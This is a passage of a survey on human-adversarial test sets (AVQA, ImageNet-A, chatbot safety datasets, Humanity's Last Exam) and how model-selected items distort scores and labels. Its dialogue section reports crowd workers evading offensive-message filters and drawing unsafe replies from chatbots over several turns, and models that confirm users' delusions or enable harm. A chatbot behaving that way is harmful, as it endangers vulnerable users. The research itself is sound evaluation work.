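*Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) describes AVQA, which has a confusingly similar name but comes from a separate team at Microsoft, the University of North Carolina and Tsinghua University. Its design is closer to ANLI's, because the researchers ran three rounds and retrained the models on the new questions after each one. For every question, the system picked one of three models at random: LXMERT or one of two sizes of UNITER. The photographs came from web pages and, in round 3, also from social media posts and films. Li and colleagues avoided COCO because the models had already trained on its images.

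Crowd workers with no special expertise wrote the questions, and they had up to five tries per photograph. After an apparent success, the writer supplied the correct answer and nine other people answered the question. The researchers removed questions on which nobody agreed, and did not count a success if more than three of the nine gave the same answer as the model.

Writers needed an average of 1.6 tries to finish with a photograph, and each verified error took about a minute. The table gives the error rates and the types of question the writers used. Li and colleagues sorted 300 questions from each round into these types, and a question could belong to more than one.

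| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent error rate | 48.9% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Validated error rate | 35.2% | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Counting | 23.3% | 30.0% | 35.3% |
| Reading text | 10.7% | 22.7% | 13.0% |
| Relations between objects | 8.3% | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| Common sense | 17.3% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Small objects | 13.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Partly hidden objects | 14.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

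In ANLI, the validated error rate fell by more than half between the first two rounds. Here it rose, although both rounds used the same kind of photograph and the round 2 models had trained on round 1 questions. Li and colleagues suspect that the writers learned the models' weaknesses faster than training corrected them. The questions seem to have become more demanding. Counting questions in round 1 were mostly about objects in plain view, while many later ones were about small or partly hidden objects. Some questions combined several difficulties. For example, "What company is on the back of the referee?" requires a model to recognise a referee, find the right part of the shirt and read it. The fall in the error rate in round 3 may have more to do with the new photographs, since film stills mostly show people, which the models handled better.

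The large UNITER model, trained on ordinary data, scored 73.82% on VQA v2 and 20.55% on AVQA. Adding training data from all three AVQA rounds raised its AVQA score only to 24.78%. BUTD, an older and simpler model that no writer had tried to fool, scored 19.71% on AVQA without the new data, so the questions were not tailored to the three models in the loop.

Training with photographs hardly helped the smaller UNITER answer AVQA questions. A version trained on ordinary questions without their photographs scored 27 points lower than the normal model on VQA v2, but about the same on AVQA. Across the three AVQA rounds, the normal model scored 17.91%, 18.55% and 20.17%, and the version without photographs scored 17.82%, 17.03% and 21.32%.

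People scored about 78% when Li and colleagues compared one person's answer with the other nine. That is lower than on AdVQA, where validators had explicitly checked whether each question was valid. The usual VQA v2 answer list also limited the models, because it lacked the answers to about 12% of the verified questions. A model that used the list perfectly would still have scored 79.28%, so the list explains only a small part of their poor results.

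Li and colleagues also tried automatic attacks on the wording of ordinary questions. TextFooler, which replaces words, took 39.5 tries per question and fooled the model 1.4% of the time. Sears, which paraphrases a question by translating it into another language and back, succeeded 11.6% of the time. A third method had an 88.6% success rate but only works on questions longer than ten words, about 5% of the total. Some of the altered questions no longer had the same answer, and some substitutions made no sense for the photograph, such as "skylights" for "windows". The comparison favours the human writers because they could ask anything, while an attack has to keep the original answer. Still, it suggests that these models had much more trouble with new kinds of question than with rewordings of existing ones.

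### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. Their dataset, ImageNet-A, covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They chose classes for which a mistake would be serious, such as labeling a Persian cat as a candle, rather than minor, such as confusing two breeds of terrier.

To build ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded photographs that users of sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist had already labelled, and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% probability. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as cats mistaken for lynxes, could appear, and graduate students picked clear photographs that showed only one of the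 classes. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier test and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions. The students picked 80 of these, or about one in a thousand of the original photographs. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore does not mean that a classifier usually fails on photographs from the web.

Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. Pre-training ResNet-50 on about ten times as much labelled data raised its score to 11.41%. DeiT-base, a transformer with a quite different design, scored 28.2%, the highest of the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested. They estimated human accuracy at about 90%, based on their own graduate students.

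Examples from the dataset suggest that the classifiers relied on colour, texture and background. They associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. One classifier labelled successive frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The training photographs allowed this reliance because ImageNet tends to show objects close up and in their usual surroundings.

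Pixel attacks exploit different weaknesses from those that the ImageNet-A photographs expose. An image altered to fool one network often fails against networks of another design, whereas the ImageNet-A photographs fooled every design that Hendrycks and colleagues tried. Perturbation training did not help, and a ResNet-50 trained that way scored 1.68% on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of the photographs did not help either, and it still classified less than 2% of the rest correctly. The failures seem to have no common pattern that a classifier could learn from some 6,000 examples.

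### How much was framing

Many ImageNet-A photographs show a small object in a large, cluttered scene. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues had volunteers draw a box around the object in each photograph and gave classifiers only the contents of the box. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%.

Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the classifier stretches every input to the same size. To separate the two effects, the researchers fed the crops to ResNet-50 with the object at roughly its original size. Accuracy was then 16.94%, so removing the background accounted for about two thirds of the gain and enlargement for the rest. Resolution mattered most for small objects. Among 868 photographs in which the object took up roughly an eighth of the image's width or height, doubling the input size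 raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

However, ResNet-50 is a poor model for measuring the effect because the dataset contains only photographs it misclassified, so almost any change to them could produce some correct answers. Networks that were not used in the filtering give a fairer estimate, and they also improved a lot. ResNeXt-101 rose from 5.85% to 34.80%, and the much stronger EfficientNet-B7 from 38.09% to 49.29%.

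Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found that a much cruder method also works. They enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the centre, without checking where the object was, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. The objects tend to be in the middle of the picture, so a model could score higher by zooming in on the centre without getting any better at recognising unusual objects.

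They also tested how accurate a classifier could be if someone always picked the best of 36 ways to frame each photograph. ResNet-50 reached 55.68%. For comparison, 36 different random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one 18% of the time. With 324 framings, ResNet-50 reached 66.68%, but this result shows little because 324 guesses could cover every class.

Framing does not explain all of the difficulty. Li, Li and colleagues collected 3,286 photographs in which the object fills a normal share of the picture but ResNet-50 still fails. Two people trained on the classes correctly labelled 79.5% and 76.7% of a 600-photograph sample, while the best classifier tested correctly labelled 49.57% of the full set. Poses, lighting and partly hidden objects probably account for much of the remaining difficulty. The team also removed 127 photographs from the original dataset that showed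 objects from several classes or that volunteers could not recognise even when told the label, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance.

Later models have nearly closed the gap with people. Taesiri and colleagues measured 71.28% accuracy on ImageNet-A for a large version of CLIP, which learned from captioned internet images instead of ImageNet's labels. Zooming in on the centre helped all the ImageNet-trained classifiers they tested, but not CLIP. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 85.4% for a version of its model that matches images to text, and 84.3% for Google's SigLIP 2. The same two models scored 82.3% and 83.1% on ordinary ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes to choose from. Photographs that nearly every classifier got wrong in 2019 are now about as easy for such models as the standard test. Some of the improvement could be because models trained on web images may have seen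 pictures from the same sources as ImageNet-A, a risk that Li, Li and colleagues pointed out in 2021.

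## Dialogue: conversations written to draw out unsafe replies

People can usually check the answer to a question about a passage or a photograph, but whether a chat message is acceptable depends on a rule about what people may say, and often on the messages before it. Facebook's AI researchers built adversarial datasets for two parts of a dialogue system, the filter that screens messages and the chatbot that writes them.

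### Fooling a filter

Dinan and colleagues started with a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowd workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers had two tries to earn each point and could earn five points per session, though the points had no cash value. After collecting 1,000 messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on the old and new data, then ran two more rounds. In those rounds, both the original classifier and the newest one had to mark a message as safe for it to succeed.

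As a control, they collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. This let them check whether any improvement after retraining came only from having more examples of offensive chat. The table gives F1 for the offensive class.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Trained on control messages | Trained on round 1 | Trained on rounds 1–2 | Trained on rounds 1–3 |
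|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Control messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |

Every score of zero came from a classifier that the writers had to fool in that round, as with BERT's 0.0% on ANLI. The control comparison is more useful. Writers never had to fool the classifier trained on control messages, yet it detected only 8 of the 100 offensive test messages from round 3. The classifier trained on round 1 detected 22, with a third as much new data and none of it from round 3.

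Retraining also made the classifier more likely to flag comments as offensive. After three rounds, it caught 86% of the offensive Wikipedia comments, up from 82%, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%.

The task got harder for the writers each round, and the share of their messages that got past the classifiers fell from 74.3% in round 1 to 31.1% in round 2 and 18.3% in round 3. These are apparent error rates because, although Dinan and colleagues found the messages clearly offensive, they describe a check by two other workers only for the safe messages in the dataset.

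Writers used less profanity in the adversarial rounds. By a standard list of bad words, 18.2% of the control messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" became more common, appearing in 2.8% of control messages and 9.8% of those from round 3. Annotators also read 100 control messages and 100 from round 1 without knowing which were which. They found figurative language in 11% of the control messages and 19% of the round 1 messages. Understanding the message required knowledge of the world, such as that many cultures object to eating cats, in 8% of the control messages and 14% of the round 1 messages. Those two differences could be due to chance in samples this small. Bullying fell from 60% to 28%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

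For another 3,000 messages, workers saw part of a friendly conversation and wrote the next line. One of them wrote "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only because the other person has just said they prefer reading to cooking. The average score rose from 1.6 points out of five in round 3 to 2.89, even though the workers now faced the classifier trained on all three rounds. The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper also reports that 76.8% of these messages got past both classifiers, which would imply a score of about 4.7.

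Retraining a BERT model on these messages worked better when it also received the earlier lines of the conversation as a separate segment, with an F1 of 66.4 compared with 59.0 without them. For a much simpler model, which averages the words of its input, the extra text lowered F1 from 37.1 to 23.6.

### Talking to a chatbot

Xu, Ju and colleagues introduced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), whose conference version is titled *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021). Crowd workers held 14-message conversations with a chatbot and tried to get it to say something unsafe. They labelled each reply as they went, marking it safe or guessing whether under 10%, under half or over half of the population would consider it unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels.

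The dataset has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. Roughly one in four chatbot replies is therefore offensive, but 79% of the conversations contain at least one. A chatbot's failure rate thus depends heavily on whether researchers count replies or conversations.

To compare chatbots on the same inputs, Xu and colleagues took 180 conversations, 30 from each of six versions of Facebook's BlenderBot, and cut them short. Each chatbot wrote the next reply, and three people judged it.

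| System | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 52.8% |
| BlenderBot | 55.0% |
| GPT-2 | 59.4% |
| BlenderBot, trained to change the subject | 78.3% |
| BlenderBot with a filter from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% |
| BlenderBot with a newer filter | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with a filter trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% |
| The same, with a second filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

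The filters clearly helped, but 180 replies are too few to rank the three unfiltered chatbots or to separate the top two systems, which differ by four replies. The 94.4% also comes from conversations that people wrote against other versions of BlenderBot, so they had no chance to look for weaknesses in the new filter.

Failure rates from live conversations avoid that problem but depend on who is talking to the chatbot. During collection, 29.4% of BlenderBot's replies were offensive, compared with 40.1% for a version trained to use fewer gendered words. On the fixed test, their rates of safe replies were almost identical, at 55.0% and 55.6%. Xu and colleagues warn against using the live figures to compare chatbots, because the workers' skill and experience varied during collection.

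A chatbot could get a perfect safety score by refusing to discuss anything. The filters work by changing the subject, so Xu and colleagues also asked people which of two chatbots they would rather talk to for a long time. People chose BlenderBot with the filter trained on the new data over plain BlenderBot in 47% of comparisons, which could differ from 50% by chance. In ordinary conversations, the filtered version changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies.

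### Whose judgment decides

Whether a reply is unsafe depends on the policy used to judge it, whereas an answer about the brand name on a television is simply right or wrong. Dinan and colleagues used the standard of a friendly chat with a stranger, which would be a poor rule for a medical chatbot. *ABench* (2026) contains 2,895 adversarial questions with reference answers, all written by experts in what it calls the Chinese value system. A low score on it could reflect different values as easily as a failure to follow the developer's own policy.

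People also disagree when they apply the same policy. When Xu and colleagues had several workers label messages as offensive or safe, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53. For comparison, ANLI's items had a kappa of about 0.7. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a large safety dataset labelled by 12 annotators, reports about 74% agreement. Language models disagree with each other too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the items in one dataset.

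Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some is sincere. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes a study in which 96 people judged 990 conversations with a chatbot. Each safety question received 40 ratings instead of the usual one to five, and the researchers repeated the exercise four months later. The raters' backgrounds affected their labels. In the related DICES data, which *SimBench* (2025) describes, raters judged the reply "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One person could find this considerate and another could find it manipulative. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that separating sincere differences from rater error and badly designed questions needs more work, while *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) argues for treating disagreement as information.

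A majority vote hides the problem. Suppose 60% of people would call a reply unsafe. A panel of three people chosen at random will call it safe

$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 \approx 35\%$$

of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the label. This matters most for good chatbots, since the best system in the table failed on only six replies. Xu and colleagues note that relying on agreement may miss what offends a minority, and that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States.

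### Attacks that take several turns

Someone talking to a chatbot can build on its last reply, while an ANLI writer who fails starts again with a new hypothesis. Xu and colleagues estimated that each further message in a conversation multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.15. If that rate held throughout, the odds at the fourteenth message would be about five times those at the second. Xu and colleagues think the odds rose because the workers were learning the particular chatbot's weaknesses, though they might also rise because a conversation has already turned hostile.

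Adding new training data improved the detection of unsafe messages more than including the earlier conversation did. On the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue test set, a filter trained on the older datasets had an F1 of 60.7. Adding the new data raised this to 78.3 when the filter was given only the latest message, and to 80.8 when it was also given the earlier ones.

Newer chatbots still do worse over several turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) scored eight models on three-turn conversations about self-treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first reply was unsafe in 25.8% of conversations, and at least one of its replies was unsafe in 97.2%. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 14.8% and 35.6%. Some increase is expected because a model has three chances to fail. If each reply were independent and as risky as the first, the totals would be about 59% for Gemini and 38% for Grok. Gemini therefore became much less safe as the conversation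 went on, while the extra chances alone could account for Grok's total. Testing only the first reply would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

### No original to measure from

Pixel attacks start from an image and AddSent starts from a passage, but a conversation written from scratch, like a newly written question, has no original from which to limit the distance. Robust accuracy has no direct equivalent either, because the worst case would have to cover every possible conversation. If testers find no unsafe reply in the time they have, one may still exist.

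Researchers can instead use a fixed transcript, as in the 180-conversation test, or hold effort constant by giving every tester the same task and number of turns. A fixed transcript gives every chatbot the same input, but the attacker can't react to the replies. Live testers can react, but their conversations with two chatbots may be quite different by the third message.

### Two tests from 2025

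*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots with 16 scripted conversations written by a clinician. In each, a user's delusion grows over 12 turns and ends in a request that could lead to harm. The scripts form eight pairs, in which one version states the delusion and harmful intent openly and the other only implies them. The user's lines stay the same whatever the chatbot replies, and the clinician did not write them to fool a particular model, so the scripts are a human-written safety test but not a human-adversarial dataset in the strict sense.

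GPT-4o-mini scored the replies of eight models. The scores for confirming delusions and enabling harm run from 0 (challenges or refuses) to 2 (fully goes along). The last column shows how often the chatbot suggested professional or social support, out of six turns where this was appropriate.

| Model | Confirms delusion | Enables harm | Suggests support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
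| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

Eight models were each tested on 16 scripts, and in 39.8% of the 128 conversations the model never suggested support. Models did worse on the scripts that only implied the danger. The averages are rough with so few scripts per model, but the gap between the best and worst models is wide. All eight models are now old.

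*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which the US standards institute NIST used live testers to evaluate seven applications from five organisations. Each application had to follow a rule for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a user's diet, or giving accurate travel advice. NIST (2025) counts both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations, so an application cannot score well by refusing everything.

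Annotators labelled 508 conversations, some with testers trying to break the rule and some with ordinary users. On a risk scale where 10 is worst, the three example applications scored as follows for rule violations:

| Task | Testers trying to break the rule | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television spoilers | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planning | 4.24 | 2.50 |

NIST cautions against comparing the rows, because each has a different application and task. Within each row, the adversarial testers found more risk, though only slightly more for travel advice. Even with a written rule, annotators often could not tell whether an application had broken it. Before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 such judgments.

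Live testers are expensive, and some newer benchmarks simulate them. *K-Bench* (2026) uses synthetic patients to test 125 model configurations on 200 mental health scenarios. A language model judges the replies, and its judgments matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items compared. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), simulated teenagers talked to 18 chatbots. When a teenager pushed back on an answer, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

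## What a score on a model-selected test set means

A score on an ordinary test set estimates how often a model will be right on new inputs from the same source. Scores on ANLI, AdVQA and ImageNet-A do not, because an item is in those test sets only if a particular model got it wrong. This selection affects the scores, the ranking of the models and the quality of the labels.

Suppose researchers have a pool of 10,000 questions and keep the 1,000 that model A gets wrong.

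| Model | Errors in the whole pool | Accuracy on the pool | Errors among the 1,000 kept | Score on the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 0% |
| B | 1,000 | 90% | 600 | 40% |
| C | 1,500 | 85% | 500 | 50% |

Model C is the least accurate of the three overall, but it ranks first on the kept set because it shares the fewest mistakes with A. A model's score on this set depends on both how many mistakes it makes and how many of them A also makes.

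Anyone who still has the other 9,000 questions can correct the distortion by averaging the scores on the two parts, weighted by size. In SNLI, for example, the easy part is 67% of the test set and the hard part is the rest, so the best full model's weighted average is 0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 ≈ 86.6%, which matches its overall score of 86.5% apart from rounding.

Human-written sets are not drawn from a natural pool of examples. ANLI's writers produced many hypotheses that failed to fool the model, but they were trying to fool it with those too. A score of 30% on AdVQA therefore doesn't mean that a model can answer 30% of the questions people ask about photographs. Even the validated error rate, which includes the failed attempts, only measures how often the model errs on questions written by people paid to find mistakes.

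### The model in the loop

The model in the loop scores close to zero by construction. In AdVQA's preprint, it scored 10.33%. Sheng and colleagues then retrained the same architecture with a different random seed, and the new copy scored 26.64%. On ordinary VQA v2 questions, the new copy did slightly worse than the original, at 71.36% against 73.56%, so its 16-point advantage on AdVQA does not reflect better general ability.

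The original model didn't score exactly zero, probably because VQA scoring gives partial credit for an answer that only one of the ten people gave, even if the validators had judged it wrong. On questions where all ten people agreed, it scored about 0.1%.

Sheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the copies. The question writers may have overfitted to quirks of the copy in the loop, or the new copy may have had an advantage because the researchers used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of every model except the one in the loop. The second explanation is unlikely to account for 16 points. Fine-tuning another model, VisualBERT, on those validation questions raised its test score by only 4.4 points, and choosing between versions uses the same data much less than fine-tuning does.

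The first explanation can hold even if the writers have learned nothing about the model. If half of all newly trained copies would answer a question correctly, it enters the dataset only when the copy in the loop gets it wrong. Other copies will still get it right half the time.

The new copy scores about the same as most other models on AdVQA, so there is no sign that the dataset is especially hard for its architecture. On ANLI, by contrast, the RoBERTa models in the loop scored 19.3% and 20.4% in rounds 2 and 3, well below the 33% expected from guessing, even though the system had switched between several copies. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

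### Rankings

A dataset that is especially hard for one class of model can rank a worse model above a better one. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa when Nie and colleagues trained them only on SNLI and MultiNLI. This version of RoBERTa was never used to select the test examples.

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MultiNLI, two sets | 86.7%, 86.4% | 90.8%, 90.6% |
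| ANLI round 1, written against BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI round 2, written against RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| ANLI round 3, written against RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa does better than BERT on both ordinary datasets but worse on the two rounds written against RoBERTa models. The gap in round 2 could be due to chance, since the test set has only 1,000 items, but the gap in round 3 is too large for that. Both models do worse than blind guessing in those rounds, so BERT's lead is not evidence that it understands the passages better.

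The pattern weakens but persists after training on ANLI's own data. RoBERTa then leads BERT by five points on the first MultiNLI set and by less than one point on rounds 2 and 3. XLNet, a third model with the same training data, scores below RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI but above it on both rounds, by 1.8 and 3.9 points. Nie and colleagues infer that the three models have different weaknesses, possibly because their pre-training text differed.

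Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that building a test set from items a particular model gets wrong creates a bad incentive. A developer can top the leaderboard with a model that makes fewer errors than the selecting model, or with one that only makes different errors, for example by avoiding any text used to pre-train the selecting model. The test would miss most of the new model's own errors, because the selecting model got those items right and they were left out of the dataset.

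The most systematic evidence on rankings comes from filtered datasets. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a version of AFLite to the validation sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense datasets. They filtered the data once with each of 18 language models, then tested fully trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set.

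Stronger filtering models generally produced harder test sets. Most of the evaluated models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed from one filter to the next, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. On the common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

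Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when Phang and colleagues tested it on the set it had been used to filter. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. This drop is hard to explain except as a selection effect. The general instability of the rankings could also be due to chance, a possibility Phang and colleagues consider. After strong filtering, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MultiNLI, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

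Phang and colleagues also tested their models on ANLI and the three *Beat the AI* sets. These were harder for every model, and stronger models still did relatively better. RoBERTa's large version scored well below chance on the two ANLI rounds written against it, while most other models scored near chance. But only two of the 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, had been in the loop for any of these datasets, and neither was among the strongest filters, which had distorted the rankings most. The data were therefore too limited to show how heavily human-written sets penalise the model in the loop, or whether a stronger model in the loop would distort the rankings as strong filters did.

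### Wrong labels

Selection also concentrates labelling mistakes, as in the earlier example of a filtered pool, and a formula shows by how much. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels in the pool, $d$ the chance that the model disagrees with a wrong label, and $r$ its error rate on soundly labelled items. Selection keeps two groups: mislabelled items on which the model disagrees with the label, which are a share $ed$ of the pool, and sound items that the model gets wrong, which are a share $(1-e)r$. The share of wrong labels among the kept items is therefore

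$$\frac{ed}{ed + (1-e)r}.$$

A better model makes the problem worse because it disagrees with more of the wrong labels and fails fewer of the sound items. The table assumes that 3% of the labels in the pool are wrong and that $d$ equals the model's accuracy, as it does when there are only two possible answers. In the last column, checkers remove 90% of the mislabelled items and no sound ones.

| Accuracy of the selecting model | Wrong labels among kept items | After checking |
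|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 92% | 26% | 3% |
| 98% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 38% |

Once the model's error rate falls to 3%, the same as the share of wrong labels in the pool, half of the kept labels are wrong. If 60% of the kept labels are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly will score only 40%. The same checkers, working just as carefully, also become less adequate as models improve.

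Checkers rejected 38% of the apparent model errors in ANLI's first round and 51% in each of the later two, but only 14% of those in AdVQA's preprint. Not all of the rejected items had wrong labels. In ANLI, the checkers could not agree on some pairs and may have misread others. In AdVQA, they also rejected questions that could be answered without the photograph.

The share of apparent model errors that checkers did not confirm was 14% in AdVQA and 51% in ANLI's second round. This difference mostly reflects how good the models were. Unconfirmed errors made up fairly similar shares of all the examples people wrote, 6.0% in AdVQA and 8.5% in the ANLI round, but confirmed errors made up 37.7% in AdVQA and only 8.1% in the ANLI round. If the visual model's confirmed error rate had also been 8.1%, about 43% of its apparent errors would have been unconfirmed.

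Phang and colleagues found a related pattern in SNLI and MultiNLI, where five annotators had labelled each validation item. The stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators agreed about the items that remained. They agreed strongly about the items removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. Low agreement doesn't prove a label is wrong, because the item may be difficult or open to two reasonable readings. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more judgments on such items and asking models to predict how people's answers are distributed, since a single correct label hides the disagreement.

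Selecting for difficulty can increase the share of bad labels even when no model is used to choose the examples. POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in a photograph, asks questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Its three versions choose the absent objects at random, by how common they are, or, in the "adversarial" version, by how often they appear alongside objects in the picture. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the photographs and found that 1.6% of the "no" labels were wrong or ambiguous in the random version and 9.5% in the adversarial version. Annotators are more likely to overlook a chair in the background of a dining room than on a ski slope.

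After the corrections, one model fell from first place to tenth in average score across the three versions, and another rose from twelfth to second. Most of the errors behind these changes were in the "yes" labels, which all three versions share, so adversarial selection was not the main cause. The models also started close together, with only 1.4 points of F1 between first and twelfth place.

### Humanity's Last Exam

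Checking is much harder when few people can answer the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, organised the exam and offered prizes of up to $5,000 per question. A version of the paper appeared in Nature as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

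Contributors first had to submit each question to several leading language models. A question with an exact answer advanced only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question advanced if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then helped improve the questions, and the final set was chosen in a second round of review.

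When Humanity's Last Exam was released, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. They attribute scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, since a model can fail a question during filtering and answer it correctly on another try. They therefore warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

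Scores have since risen well above zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that all reported scores were still below 30% in mid-2025. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the text-only questions. *FUSE* (2026) reports 52.1% for a single try, but on 649 questions chosen after removing those that no response had answered correctly. Removing those questions raises the score, whereas the exam's original filter lowered it.

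Some of the apparent difficulty of Humanity's Last Exam came from faulty questions and answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to audit 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Scale AI later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers.

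Ríos links the errors to the rule that a question had to defeat the models. The review was also less thorough than the questions required. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its accuracy. An ANLI verifier can usually judge a pair by reading it, but someone checking an advanced mathematics problem may have to solve it.

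In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam with experts and language models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The exam is better than these numbers suggest, because many revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions before and after correction. The last two columns cover only those where the question or answer changed.

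| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For the first three models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones. This implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score. The corrections hardly altered the order of the seven models with published results, so the faults distorted the scores more than the ranking. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than these seven.

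A small error rate among the submissions could be enough to explain a quarter of the exam being faulty. Models failed on roughly 19% of the logged attempts. If 5% of the submissions had a faulty question or answer, nearly all of those would have passed the filter and made up about a quarter of the questions that reached the reviewers, assuming that attempts correspond roughly to separate questions. If the reviewers then rejected good and bad questions at equal rates, about a quarter of the final exam would also have been faulty.

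One corrected question concerns speculative decoding, a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model should accept a draft if both models are the same. The official answer was less than 100%, because different computing routines round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. A model that gave the theoretical answer to the original question would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question qualify for the exam.

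The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues used language models to flag doubtful questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. This method finds a wrong official answer more easily when models disagree with it than when they give the same wrong answer. Correcting mainly the official answers that models disagree with raises the models' scores.

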